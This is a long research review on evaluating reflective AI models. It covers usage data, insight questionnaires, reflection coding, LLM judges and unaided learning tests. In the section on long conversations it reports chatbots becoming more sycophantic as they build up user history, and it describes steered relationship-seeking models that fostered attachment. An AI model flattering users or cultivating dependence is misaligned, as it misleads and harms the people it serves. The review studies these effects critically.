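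According to MIT Media Lab's *OpenAI study finds links between ChatGPT use and loneliness*, people who spent more time with the chatbot each day tended to report more loneliness, emotional dependence and problematic use. But they chose how much time to spend, so the extra use may not have caused these outcomes. Loneliness may lead people to use a chatbot more, and a recent break-up may make someone both lonelier and more talkative. Fang warned against concluding that more use necessarily harms people, and pointed out that the study had no comparison group without a chatbot.

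Causation may well run in both directions. According to research cited in *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026), longer-term users of AI companions often started because they felt lonely, and continued use could then deepen their disconnection from people offline. To measure the effect of time spent with an assistant, researchers would have to assign some people to use it for longer than others.

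*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025), a newer and larger study, comes closer to the conflict between the two selves. It separates "liking" an AI from "wanting" more of it. The researchers altered the internal activity of Llama-3.1-70B, a Meta model, to produce five versions ranging from cold and formal to strongly relationship-seeking. The warmest versions joked, claimed to have feelings and showed a personal interest in the user. In the main trial, the researchers asked 2,028 UK adults to talk to one of the versions for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

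At first, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale than the relationship-avoiding ones. By the twentieth session the gap had shrunk to 4 points, because people had tired of the relationship-seeking versions and got used to the others. They found the two kinds about equally helpful throughout. People with the relationship-seeking versions felt sadder when the conversations ended, by 6 points on average, and this difference grew over the month. They also expressed about 6 points more desire for future AI companionship. Kirk and colleagues found no benefit to their emotional or social health.

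A moderately relationship-seeking version scored highest for engagement and attachment, while the most extreme version put people off. Kirk and colleagues estimate that the typical model released in 2025 was fairly close to the moderate version.

For 23% of participants, wanting increased over the month while liking declined, which Kirk and colleagues regard as a possible sign of dependence. That figure alone is weak evidence, because about a quarter of people would show this combination by chance if liking and wanting each rose or fell at random. The comparison between randomly assigned groups is better evidence. For every 23 people who used a relationship-seeking version instead of a relationship-avoiding one, about one more person showed the pattern. It was about one more for every 11 people when the relationship-seeking version came with personal conversations and the comparison group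 talked to a relationship-avoiding version about politics.

Many reflective assistants are meant for personal conversation. People randomly assigned to discuss personal and emotional matters relied more on the AI by the end of the month than those assigned to discuss British policy, and the gap grew from 7 points in the first week to 10 in the fourth. They also ended the month in slightly worse emotional health, though the difference was only 0.06 standard deviations. This may reflect a missed benefit rather than harm, because the policy group ended up in better emotional health than a separate group who had talked to the AI only once, while the personal group did not. This last comparison is weaker because the researchers hadn't randomly assigned people between the monthly and one-off studies.

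None of these measures directly shows compulsive use. People can be sad that a conversation is over without struggling to stop, and the trial's schedule, not the participants, determined how often most conversations took place. A third trial gives some reason not to assume that companion chatbots are especially addictive. In the trial, described in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), researchers assigned people to spend three weeks either chatting with Replika, a popular AI companion, or playing word games. According to the summary in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), the chatbot had no overall effect on the social health of the 183 participants, and four weeks after the trial the word games had proved more habit-forming. A product can evidently create a habit of returning without being harmful or profound.

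### How a long conversation changes the assistant

A company might study long conversations to learn about its users, assuming that the assistant behaves the same way throughout. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Extended AI Interactions Shape Sycophancy and Perspective Mimesis*, tested that assumption with real conversations. For two weeks, 38 American students each asked a chatbot their ordinary questions in one continuous conversation, sending 90 messages on average. The researchers then asked two models for advice on personal disputes from Reddit, with and without each student's conversation history. An LLM judge (a language model that scores text against written criteria) checked whether the replies acknowledged any wrongdoing by the user.

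Claude 4 Sonnet's replies were sycophantic 59% of the time without the history and 71% of the time with it. GPT-4.1-Mini started at 89%, so it had less room to rise, and it reached 91%. A later version of the study covered five models. Zewe reports in *Personalization features can make LLMs more agreeable* that the history made four of them more agreeable, and that the largest increases came when a model had a condensed profile of the user in its memory. Some models also became more agreeable when the researchers gave them synthetic conversations that contained nothing about the user, so the length of the text may sometimes matter on its own.

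Mirroring of political views followed a different pattern. The models reflected a user's perspective more only when they could infer it accurately from the history. The students judged these inferences accurate about half the time.

The study is small, and companies have since replaced both models in the first version, so the percentages are not a guide to current products. The finding still makes usage data harder to interpret. If people in their third week with an assistant say it understands them better than it used to, it may have learned something useful about them, or it may have started agreeing with them more. Short sessions don't avoid the problem, since the students built up their histories over many separate days. A company can check whether a long history makes its assistant more agreeable by sending it the same test messages with an empty history and with a long one.

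### A journaling trial in which more time did not mean more action

Time spent is a particularly poor guide when two versions of a product ask people to think in different ways. In *Breaking Negative Cycles*, Kim, Shim and colleagues (2026) studied 20 people who each had a recurring regret or an unmet wish, such as a disagreement that kept escalating. Over 15 days, they recorded spoken journal entries on their phones. On days 5, 10 and 15, they read the transcripts, imagined what they could have done differently, and wrote plans of the form "if this happens, then I will do that". The system had no AI assistant, but its prompts served much the same purpose as a reflective assistant's questions.

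Kim and colleagues randomly gave half of the participants a single open-ended prompt for each task. The other half, the guided group, got a series of questions based on the psychologist James Gross's account of emotion regulation. Gross identifies five ways people can influence an emotion, from choosing which situations to enter to managing their reactions once an emotion has begun. The table shows each group's averages.

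| | Open-ended prompts | Guided prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Total time spent journaling | 36.3 minutes | 28.1 minutes |
| Journal entries | 11.1 | 8.9 |
| Alternatives imagined | 2.0 | 3.6 |
| Obstacles identified | 3.1 | 7.4 |
| Action plans written in a planning session | 3.3 | 6.5 |

The guided participants also reported carrying out about 1.2 more plans per five-day period (p = .036). One person with the open-ended prompts said in an interview, "I often repeated myself ... I wasn't moving forward." Yet a company comparing the two versions by minutes or number of entries would have picked the open-ended one.

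Kim and colleagues found no significant differences in total time or number of entries, so it's fairer to say that the groups spent similar amounts of time than to say that the guided group spent less. With ten people in each group, the trial could easily have missed a real difference. The guided participants' entries also seemed to get longer over the days. This trend was exactly at the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = .050), and Kim and colleagues call it significant in one passage and not significant in another.

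The planning results also need care. The guided questions asked about five aspects of each situation, so people could be expected to list more obstacles. They also had nearly twice as many plans to carry out, and may not have followed through on a larger share of them. The p-values for the planning counts, all below one in a hundred million, are implausibly small for a comparison of two groups of ten people. The analysis apparently treated repeated responses from one person as responses from different people. Coping flexibility, the ability to notice that a way of coping isn't working and change it, improved by statistically similar amounts in both groups. The study had no comparison group that didn't keep a journal, so the improvement might have happened anyway.

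The trial is therefore weak evidence that guided prompts work better. It illustrates well how little can be learned from the time logs, because one group wrote twice as many plans as another with similar logs.

### Stated intentions and logged visits

Much of the research on whether sycophancy brings people back relies on what they say they will do. Cheng and colleagues, for example, asked people how likely they were to return but did not record whether they did. People may intend to return and then forget, or they may return out of habit to something they had resolved to give up. The second case matters most for compulsive use.

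A one-off study by Kirk and colleagues gives a reason not to treat intentions as forecasts. Its 1,506 participants each had a single conversation with the AI and answered questions again a month later. By then, which version of the AI they had talked to made no significant difference to their desire for AI companionship. An intention that someone states just after a pleasant chat may be equally short-lived.

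Kirk and colleagues also tested behaviour. At the end of the month, participants could choose to spend extra time saying goodbye to their AI, and 44% did. People with relationship-seeking versions had expressed a clearly stronger desire for future companionship than people with relationship-avoiding ones, but on average they were no more likely to say goodbye. The average hides differences between versions, as goodbyes were most common with the moderately warm one but also fairly common with the coldest. The test measured a single goodbye rather than regular return visits.

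MIT Media Lab's *OpenAI MIT research collaboration affective use and emotional wellbeing in ChatGPT* describes how OpenAI ran an automated analysis of nearly 40 million ChatGPT interactions and combined it with user surveys. Data on this scale can show who uses the chatbot heavily and how they feel about it. But they have the same weakness as the usage data in the MIT trial, because users decided for themselves how much to talk.

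A better test would randomly give people a more or a less sycophantic version of the same assistant, let them use it freely for several weeks, and log every visit. Companies could do this with an ordinary A/B test, but they would also need to measure compulsive use, for instance by asking a random sample of users after a session whether they would rather have stopped sooner. Kleinberg and colleagues argue that even a little extra data of this kind can help a company work out whether its longer sessions benefit users.

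### The case for engagement data

Some engagement is necessary for a reflective assistant to help its users, but more engagement doesn't guarantee more benefit. Excellent questions won't help a student who closes the assistant after the first one, and a journaling programme that needs three weeks to have an effect will fail if most people leave after three days.

Logs are also useful for finding faults. If people suddenly start to leave at the same point in a conversation, something there has probably broken or annoyed them. Gradschool.chat's designers learned from the many short, impersonal conversations, without a survey, that a lot of visitors wanted to use it as a reference desk.

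Measuring over a longer period can correct some of the errors of measuring over a shorter one. Participants in the month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues came to like the plainer versions more over time, so a company that looked only at first sessions would have underrated those versions. For an assistant that people find demanding at first, retention after a month would be a somewhat fairer test, provided they still have a reason to use it then.

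Low usage can also have causes unrelated to the quality of the reflection. Several people in the journaling trial struggled to find a private place to talk, and one found it hardest to remember the journal on a busy day. A daily reminder would increase return visits and would probably help that person.

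## What users report and write about their own insight

A journaling app's logs can record that someone wrote for ten minutes every evening, but to find out whether the writing deepened that person's understanding, an evaluator has to ask them or read what they wrote. Researchers have developed questionnaires for asking users and coding schemes for analyzing their writing. Both give better evidence of understanding than session length does, but they rely on the user's own account, which can be wrong even when it is sincere.

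### Why reflecting more is different from gaining insight

Grant, Franklin and Langford (2002) designed the Self-Reflection and Insight Scale to measure separately how much people examine their thoughts, feelings and behaviour and how clearly they understand them. People rate each of its 20 statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 6 (strongly agree).

| Part of the scale | Statements | Example | Possible total |
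|---|---|---|---|
| Self-reflection | 12 | "I frequently examine my feelings" | 12 to 72 |
| Insight | 8 | "I usually know why I feel the way I do" | 8 to 48 |

Some statements count in reverse. Someone who strongly agrees with "My behavior often puzzles me" gets 1 point towards insight instead of 6.

Three psychologists wrote 30 candidate statements, and 260 psychology students responded to them. Grant and colleagues then used factor analysis, which groups statements whose answers tend to rise and fall together, and dropped the statements that fitted badly. Statements about wanting to reflect and about actually reflecting ended up in the same group, so the self-reflection score partly measures interest in reflecting. The self-reflection and insight scores were both fairly stable. When 28 students took the questionnaire twice, seven weeks apart, their two scores correlated at 0.77 for self-reflection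 and 0.78 for insight.

In another study, Grant and colleagues compared 121 students' scores with their answers to established questionnaires. Students with higher insight scores reported less stress (a correlation of −0.35), less anxiety (−0.31) and somewhat more flexible thinking (0.26). Students with higher reflection scores reported more anxiety (0.32) and more stress (0.21).

Self-reflection and insight scores were almost unrelated in the first study (a correlation of −0.03), and in the later one, students who reflected more tended to report less insight (−0.31). Grant and colleagues had expected people who kept a diary about their thoughts and feelings to score higher on both. The 37 diary keepers scored higher on self-reflection than the other 84 students (51.0 against 48.1), but lower on insight (25.4 against 27.1).

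Keeping a diary may not have caused this difference, because the students had decided for themselves whether to keep one. People who are confused or anxious may have more reason to start. Grant and colleagues also suggest that people reflect on themselves in two styles. In one, they work out how to reach a goal or solve a problem. In the other, they try to understand or contain their own reactions, and can get stuck doing so. The self-reflection score doesn't distinguish the two, so a rise after a month with a journaling assistant could mean that users are making progress or that they are ruminating more.

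The insight score records only how clear people feel about themselves, so a company that looks only at this score could be misled. Someone who wrongly believes that they always picked jobs to please their father could still get a high score. An assistant could raise the score by offering every user a neat, flattering explanation, while a more careful assistant might lower it for a while by casting doubt on an explanation the user had held for years.

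The scale may also need adjusting for new groups of users. In Grant and colleagues' second round of factor analysis, "I am usually aware of my thoughts" no longer fitted with the other insight statements. Askun and Cetin (2017) tested the scale on 659 university students in Turkey, and a version with 10 statements fitted the students' answers better than the original 20.

### Asking about the system instead of the person

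The Self-Reflection and Insight Scale measures people's general habits, which one conversation is unlikely to change. *The Development and Validation of the Technology-Supported Reflection Inventory* (Bentvelzen, Niess and colleagues, 2021) presents nine statements about the system itself, for designers who want to compare prototypes quickly. Users rate each statement from 1 to 7, so the total ranges from 9 to 63.

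Three of the statements are about insight, such as "Using the system gives me ideas on how to overcome challenges". Another three are about exploration, such as "I enjoy exploring my data with the system". The last three are about comparison with other people, such as "The system helps me to discuss my data with others".

The word "data" makes the inventory hard to use with most reflective assistants. Bentvelzen and colleagues developed it with 176 people who used tracking technology such as smartwatches, and six of its nine statements refer to the user's data. Someone who has just talked to a chatbot about doctoral programmes would hardly know how to answer them. A system can also score high without giving users any insight. With top marks on the six data statements and the lowest mark on all three insight statements, it would score 45, which is more than the ordinary fitness dashboard scored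 in the inventory's main validation test.

For that test, Bentvelzen and colleagues showed 56 people a picture of a dashboard with fitness tracker data from a man called Brian, and asked them to respond as if they were him. Some saw the ordinary dashboard, and the others saw one with added questions to encourage reflection. The version with questions averaged 46.9 and the ordinary one 42.0 (p = .041). But nobody had used either dashboard, so anyone who agreed that it had changed how they approached things was imagining a change in Brian. The result shows that people expect questions to help them reflect, but not whether the questions would help.

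The other checks were more reassuring but small. People's scores on the inventory correlated only modestly (0.38) with their scores on the Self-Reflection and Insight Scale, which suggests that it measures something besides the user's personality. When 20 people rated their own tracking technology twice, two weeks apart, the test-retest reliability was 0.73 (95% confidence interval 0.42 to 0.88).

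Bentvelzen and colleagues recommend the inventory for comparing designs in the same setting, and caution against treating a score as an absolute measure of reflection. A team with a conversational assistant could ask users to rate the inventory's three insight statements after several weeks, when they have had time to change something. It should then ask those who agree what they changed, because an answer like "I now phone my sister before I reply to her emails" is more informative than a 6 out of 7.

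### When things feel clearer than they are

Both questionnaires depend on people's ability to tell how well they understand something. Rozenblit and Keil (2002) gave a well-known reason to doubt this ability, the illusion of explanatory depth. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes their procedure. Participants first learned to use a seven-point scale from examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding. They rated how well they understood the workings of 48 items, such as a zipper and a can opener. For four of these, they then wrote out every step of how the item works and how each step causes the next. Next they tried to answer a question that required understanding the mechanism, and read an expert's explanation. Finally, they rated their understanding again.

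People rated their understanding higher before they had to explain than afterwards. They overestimated their understanding of causal mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts such as capital cities, stories such as film plots, or procedures such as cooking pasta. One likely reason is that people confuse knowing how to use something with knowing how it works. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* gives the example of someone trying to pair a phone with a speaker who asks, "How does this work?" They want instructions, not an explanation of short-range radio waves. The question's ambiguity can also mislead people when they rate their own understanding.

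*Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* argues that the illusion of understanding will grow as search engines and AI make answers easier to get, because people may believe they know whatever they can easily look up. This is a prediction, not a measurement of how assistants affect their users. A reflective assistant could reduce the illusion if it gets people to explain things themselves, as Rozenblit and Keil did.

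But such an assistant would do badly on before-and-after ratings. Suppose a student rates her understanding of the seasons at 6 out of 7. The assistant asks her to explain them, and she starts to say that the Earth is closer to the Sun in summer, then remembers that Australia has winter then. By the end of the session she has worked out most of the explanation, but she rates herself at 5, one point lower, even though she understands more than before.

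An evaluator could ask her at the end to rate her earlier understanding again. If she now puts it at 2, the loss becomes a gain of 3. The correction makes sense in her case, but it also gives users who just want to feel they have made progress an easy way to report it.

Deslauriers and colleagues (2019) found a similar mismatch in classrooms. Undergraduates learned more in active classes, where they worked on problems themselves, than in lectures, but felt that they had learned less. A larger gap would make it hard for an assistant that asks questions to compete with one that explains everything fluently.

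Students do not always feel that they learn more from lectures. In *Active Versus Passive Learning in Large-Group Sessions in Medical School*, a randomised crossover trial, medical students reported learning more in the active sessions and enjoying them more. The researchers suggest that more experienced students may be better at judging their own learning, or that the content made the difference. *Instructor facilitation mediates students’ negative perceptions of active learning instruction* reports a survey in which 67.5% of students in classes with a lot of group activity felt they had learned a great deal, compared with 77% in classes with little. The survey compared existing classes, so the students and teachers may have differed in other ways too.

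The medical students' answers suggest that an evaluator couldn't correct the scores of question-asking assistants by adding a fixed amount. People may underrate or overrate what they learn from effort, depending on who they are and what they are learning.

AI can also widen the gap between performance and self-assessment. Fernandes and colleagues (2026), in *AI Makes You Smarter but None the Wiser*, found that people did better on tasks with an LLM but became overconfident about their accuracy. de Jong (2026), in *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement*, adds that most participants sent only one prompt, and concludes that the AI took away an opportunity to practise monitoring their own thinking. Such users would probably report that they had understood the task, and their correct answers would seem to confirm it. An evaluator needs to compare their confidence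 with their accuracy to detect the problem.

Users are still the best source on some matters, such as whether a question confused them or which conversation they keep thinking about. Their ratings of how well they understand a subject are also worth collecting alongside test scores, because the ratings can distinguish a user who thinks they have mastered the subject from one with the same score who knows what they are missing.

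### Levels of reflection in a piece of writing

Researchers can score the depth of reflection in what people write instead of asking them whether they reflected. Fleck and Fitzpatrick (2010) set out five levels of reflection that many designers of reflective technology have drawn on.

| Level | What the writer does |
|---|---|
| 0. Description | Recounts what happened without explaining it |
| 1. Reflective description | Gives reasons, but doesn't consider alternatives |
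| 2. Dialogic reflection | Looks for connections, weighs other explanations or takes another person's view |
| 3. Transformative reflection | Changes a basic assumption or way of acting as a result |
| 4. Critical reflection | Considers the wider social or ethical context |

Here is an invented journal entry that reaches three of the levels:

> On Tuesday I turned down the team leader job. I said no because I hate telling people what to do. But I ran the school fair last year and loved it, so maybe I'm really afraid of getting the blame, and my manager probably thinks I'm just not interested.

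The first sentence is description (level 0). In the second, the writer gives a reason without questioning it, which is reflective description (level 1). In the third, the writer finds evidence against that reason, considers another, and imagines how the refusal looked to someone else, which is dialogic reflection (level 2). The entry would reach level 3 if the writer stopped thinking of themselves as someone who hates leading and behaved differently because of it. To reach level 4, they might ask why their company blames team leaders for decisions made higher up.

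The coder has to choose how to score even this short entry. It gets a 2 if the score is the highest level reached, but a 1 if the score is the average of its sentences. Using the highest level rewards a single good thought in a page of narrative, while averaging penalises people who describe the event before they analyse it. Scores from studies that use different rules aren't comparable, even if the levels have the same names.

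A higher level isn't always better for the user. Someone deciding between two supervisors may need a careful comparison at level 2 and have no use for a critique of the university system. The coder can't tell whether fear of blame is the writer's real motive. The score measures the kind of reasoning on the page, so a mistaken explanation can reach level 2 as easily as a correct one.

### Agreement between coders, and scoring by machine

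Because these judgements are partly subjective, researchers usually have two people code some of the same texts independently. They often report Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Suppose two coders sort 100 passages into description and deeper reflection, and each puts 70 of them into description. They agree on 84. Sorting at random in the same proportions would produce 58% agreement (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3), so kappa is (0.84 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58), or about 0.62.

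A high kappa shows that the coders apply the rules in the same way, but both could still be overrating elegant prose. The number of texts they both coded also matters. Neshaei, Davis and Käser (2026), in *Moving Beyond Review*, report an excellent kappa of 0.87 for the depth of students' reflections, but they calculated it from ten texts, and one coder then scored the rest alone.

An LLM judge is much cheaper than a second coder and can read every text users write, but its mistakes may be concentrated in the passages that matter most. Neshaei and colleagues had GPT-4o label the parts of a reflection in 96 texts and compared its labels with existing human ones. They report balanced accuracy, which gives rare and common categories equal weight. GPT-4o scored 0.86 on descriptions of events, but only 0.50 on evaluation and 0.37 on analysis. A company relying on these labels could tell fairly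 well whether its users had described what happened, but would learn very little about whether they had analysed it. Newer models may do better, but the company would have to check them against human coders on its own users' writing to find out.

A program that looks for something rare can also seem better than it is. Louie, Converse and colleagues (2026), in *Micro-Randomized Trial of an AI-Simulated Practice Tool for Therapeutic Skills*, trained language models to spot good and bad uses of counselling skills in transcripts. The model for good self-disclosure, when a therapist usefully mentions their own experience, was right 92% of the time. But its F1 score, which is high only if a model finds most of the real cases and raises few false alarms, was 0.33. Therapists seldom disclosed anything, so the model could be right most of the time by answering no. Critical reflection is probably rare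 in most journals too, so an LLM judge could miss nearly all of it and still have high overall accuracy.

### How the prompts can produce the score

The study by Neshaei and colleagues also shows how much a depth score can depend on the questions people have just answered. They built a writing tool called Pensée and tested it with 93 students training as medical assistants in Switzerland. In the first week, the students wrote about something at work that had not gone as planned. In the second, they used the tool to write about a situation they had handled well. Up to a week later, they wrote about another problem at work, this time without the tool.

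The researchers randomly assigned 45 students to a version with a chatbot, which asked them about the experience and pulled out key points from their answers. The other 48 got the same questions in the same order on a plain form. Both groups received automatic feedback on the structure of their drafts.

The coder scored depth on nine points, such as explaining why something went well or badly, connecting it to another experience, and planning to act differently. For structure, the coder gave one point for each of six components, including feelings and an action plan. The table shows the average scores.

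| | First week | With the tool | Afterwards, without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth with the chatbot (0 to 1) | 0.29 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Depth with the plain form (0 to 1) | 0.28 | 0.47 | 0.33 |
| Structure with the chatbot (0 to 6) | 2.13 | 4.38 | 2.40 |
| Structure with the plain form (0 to 6) | 2.10 | 4.71 | 2.42 |

Both groups improved a lot while they had the tool, and the chatbot made no significant difference. Most of the gain had disappeared by the final session, although the students had just reread their earlier, better reflection. Only the group with the plain form kept a significant gain in the part of the depth score that covered reasons, skills and future changes.

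The improvement with the tool is also less impressive than it looks, because Neshaei and colleagues based the questions and the scoring on the same account of good reflection. If a tool asks people what they would do differently and the coder awards a point for including that, scores will rise as long as people answer. The change of subject could also have affected the scores, since it is probably easier to explain why something went well when it did. No group wrote without questions in the second week, so the trial can't separate these effects from the benefits of the tool.

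The students' behaviour suggests that the chatbot added so little because most of them used it much like the form. Only three asked it a follow-up question, each about what a word meant. The chatbot group rated it slightly higher than the other group rated the form on all six questions about their experience, including usefulness, but none of the differences was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

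In *ReflectEd*, Sakib, Tarin and colleagues (2025) compared two schedules of AI prompts. Twenty students worked in pairs on a poster for a week. They met at the start and end of the week, and in between they wrote reflections in response to prompts based on their first meeting. Half the pairs followed the regular schedule, and the other half followed a deeper one that added a session on what they would change and let them read their partner's earlier reflection.

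The researchers designed the prompts with Fleck and Fitzpatrick's levels in mind but coded the writing on a different scale, with four levels: non-reflection, understanding, reflection and critical reflection.

| | Regular schedule | Deeper schedule |
|---|---|---|
| Average depth, days 1, 3 and 5 (1 to 4) | 2.09 | 2.25 |
| Depth on day 5 only | 2.20 | 2.89 |
| Time per reflection | 180 seconds | 228 seconds |
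| Share of assigned reflections completed | 97% | 80% |
| How prepared students felt for the final meeting (1 to 5) | 3.84 | 4.15 |

Sakib and colleagues describe these as patterns and make no causal claim, which is sensible with ten students in each group. The two groups had almost the same depth scores on the first two days. The difference appeared on day 5, when students on the deeper schedule could see what their partner had written, so the partner may have helped more than the AI. These students also skipped a fifth of their reflections. If they skipped days when they had little to say, the reflections they did write would make the group look more reflective than it was.

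### Text length and borrowed ideas

Counting words is faster than coding responses, but it would have been misleading in the ReflectEd study. Students on the deeper schedule often wrote shorter responses even though they spent longer on them. They may have been choosing their words more carefully or tired of the exercise.

Louie and colleagues used length as a measure, though they called it an "imperfect proxy for depth". Their 25 trainee psychotherapists practised for five weeks by talking to patients simulated by an LLM. After every practice session, the researchers randomly assigned the trainee one of four exercises, a design called a micro-randomised trial because it randomises the same person repeatedly. The trainee reflected either on the whole session or on particular replies they had given, with or without AI feedback.

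The trainees wrote much more when they reflected on particular replies, and most of all when they also had AI feedback. But the difference is better evidence of whether they wrote anything than of how deeply they thought. They completed only 1 of 48 reflections on whole sessions, compared with 16 of 88 on particular replies. A software fault also affected nearly half of the whole-session exercises the system assigned, so trainees didn't always see the questions. Louie and colleagues excluded those exercises from their main analysis, which left little data for comparison.

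The trainees also rated reflection on particular replies with AI feedback as the most valuable exercise, at 5.90 out of 7, against 4.61 for reflecting on the whole session without feedback. In their next practice session, however, they asked significantly fewer strong questions, according to an automatic classifier. Louie and colleagues suggest that the trainees may have been trying out other techniques. The drop could also be due to chance, since this was an exploratory analysis of several skills. Despite the long reflections and high ratings, there was no measurable improvement in the skills that the researchers tracked.

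This trial also shows, unusually, where the ideas in a reflection come from. The AI suggested an alternative to each reply, and the trainees then wrote what they would say given another chance. Of 17 such responses, ten combined the trainee's own wording with the AI's, two kept the original reply, and five repeated the AI's suggestion word for word. A coder who read only the final versions could have given those five full marks for the AI's work.

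The same could be true of the journal entry about the team leader job. If the assistant had asked, "Could you be afraid of getting the blame?", the best idea in the entry would have come from the assistant. A coder with the full conversation can mark who first raised each idea and look for what the user added, such as the memory of the school fair. Borrowing an idea isn't necessarily a bad sign, since people often learn from suggestions they have thought over and accepted. But a coder can't distinguish this from polite agreement from the text alone.

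### Polished writing and practised answers

Coders can also mistake fluent writing for depth. Consider two more invented entries about the same job:

> This experience has challenged my deepest assumptions about leadership and opened up new perspectives on who I am.

> Don't think it was the bossing people about. More that if it goes wrong it's on me. Not sure.

The first uses the vocabulary of level 3 without naming any assumption or perspective. The second is clumsy, but the writer has rejected one explanation, proposed another and admitted doubt. Coders can guard against this by requiring evidence for each level, such as underlining the old assumption and the new one before scoring an entry as transformative. People who write little, or write in a second language, would still be at a disadvantage, because a coder can't give credit for unwritten thoughts.

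Users may learn what a good reflection is supposed to look like. Pensée showed students definitions and examples of the six components and marked each one as present or missing. A student who sees a cross next to "feelings" can fix it by adding "I was nervous", even if this leads to no further thought. Some entries in ReflectEd also had an audience, and Sakib and colleagues warn that people may write to impress a partner who will read them.

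Repetition could make the problem worse. de Jong compares reflective prompts to security warnings, which people learn to dismiss automatically, and expects users to learn to answer the prompts without thinking too. Pensée's students' answers to the chatbot fell from an average of 24.5 words in the first three messages to 8.5 in the last three, and answers on the plain form shrank similarly. The later questions may have needed shorter answers, but boredom is at least as plausible. So if an assistant asks the same questions every evening, its users' journals will probably become more predictable, and a coder who has read a month of them may find it hard to tell which answers still took any thought.

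Coding what users write is most useful for improving the assistant's questions. If people respond to "What happened next?" with pure description and to "What else could explain it?" with real alternatives, designers know which question to keep. They can learn this from a few dozen entries, especially if the coders don't know which question each writer received. They can also find out where users get stuck. If students using a study assistant always give a reason but never consider a second one, the assistant needs a different follow-up question, and a satisfaction rating would not have revealed this pattern.

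## Testing users without the assistant

A coder who reads someone's reflections can't always tell the writer's ideas from the assistant's. A test taken without the assistant avoids this problem. The last session of the Pensée study was such a test, and most of the students' improvement had vanished by then. Other researchers have run similar tests on school mathematics and programming, where the answers are easier to mark.

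### How an unaided test works

The evaluator tests everyone at the start and then randomly decides who gets the assistant. After people have used it, the evaluator takes it away and gives both groups new questions of similar difficulty. Some questions should require an explanation in the person's own words. Others should test transfer, which means applying what the person understood in one case to a different case. To measure retention, the evaluator tests people again after days or weeks.

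Suppose 200 students are learning probability, and half of them practise with an assistant. The average scores in this table are invented.

| | With the assistant | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Test at the start | 40% | 40% |
| Practice problems | 85% | 60% |
| Unaided test the next day | 50% | 58% |
| Unaided test on an unfamiliar kind of problem | 30% | 42% |
| Unaided test four weeks later | 38% | 50% |

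During practice, the assistant seems to add 25 points to its users' scores. The next day, its users score 10 points higher than at the start, which a company without a control group might report as a success. But the control group has gained 18 points, so the assistant has reduced its users' gain by 8 points. Four weeks later, its users score slightly lower than at the start.

The result depends on what the control group does. If its members do nothing, the test shows whether using the assistant is better than not studying. If they spend the same time with a textbook, it shows whether the assistant is a good use of that time. A company that wants to know whether its assistant's questions help should compare it with a version that gives answers, or with the same questions on paper.

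Even excellent work done with the assistant can't replace a test without it. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026), a study of 10,419 users of the programming site Codeforces, points out that one programmer may use AI instead of practising and another may use it to practise better. Both can produce the same work but gain different amounts of skill.

### Two kinds of chatbot in a Turkish school

In 2025, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues published a field experiment, *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, in PNAS. Their 2024 working paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, describes the design. Nearly 1,000 students at a large high school in Turkey took part in four 90-minute mathematics sessions. In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic, the students practised, and then they took an exam without books or laptops.

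The researchers randomly assigned whole classes to one of three ways of practising. The control group had only their books and notes. Others could use GPT Base, an ordinary GPT-4 chat window. The rest had GPT Tutor, which used the same model but was given the correct solutions, teachers' notes on common mistakes, and instructions to give hints without revealing the answer. In the table, the score for each chatbot group is the control group's average plus the estimated effect of that chatbot.

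| | Practice | Exam |
|---|---|---|
| Books and notes | 28.4% | 32.1% |
| GPT Base | 42.1% | 26.7% |
| GPT Tutor | 64.5% | 31.7% |

Compared with the control group, GPT Base raised practice scores by 48% and lowered exam scores by 17% (5.4 percentage points). GPT Tutor more than doubled practice scores, but its estimated effect on exam scores was −0.4 percentage points, with a 95% margin of roughly 2.5 points either way, so it may have slightly raised or lowered them.

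GPT Base also made many mistakes. When the researchers sent it the students' most common message, "What is the answer?", it was right only 51% of the time. The errors might have misled students, but their losses on the exam were not clearly larger for the kinds of problem that GPT Base most often got wrong. Bastani and colleagues think the losses came mainly from students using it as a crutch. The experiment can't show how much the hints alone helped, because GPT Tutor also had the correct solutions.

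The students misjudged the chatbots' effects. Those who used GPT Base didn't think they had learned less, and those who used GPT Tutor thought they had done significantly better on the exam. A satisfaction survey would probably have missed the harm from one chatbot and exaggerated the benefit of the other.

The exam came right after practice, and each exam problem closely resembled a practice problem, so the experiment didn't test retention or transfer to very different problems. The experiment also used a model from 2023. Newer models make far fewer mistakes in school mathematics, which might make copying their answers even more tempting.

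### Anthropic's study of programmers

Shen and Tamkin (2026) found a similar loss among adults in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, a study at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. They recruited 52 people who used Python regularly but had never used Trio, a Python library for running several tasks at once. Everyone had up to 35 minutes to write two short programs. Half could use an assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, which would write the complete solution if asked. Everyone then took a quiz, without AI, on the ideas behind Trio, reading code and finding errors.

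The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the group without AI averaged 67% (d = 0.74), according to Anthropic's summary. Shen and Tamkin also give the difference as 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points rather than 17, but the conclusion is the same. Everyone in the AI group finished both programs, while four of the 26 people without AI did not finish the second. The AI group was about two minutes faster on average, which was not a significant difference.

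The gap was largest on questions about finding errors. People without AI had run into more errors and had to fix them on their own, which may be how they learned to recognise them. This group also reported learning more, so the self-ratings in this study correctly showed which group had learned more.

Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the people in the AI group by how they had used it.

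| Way of using the assistant | People | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed their own errors | 7 | 65% |
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% |
| Asked a few questions, then had it write everything | 4 | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it find or check for errors | 4 | 24% |

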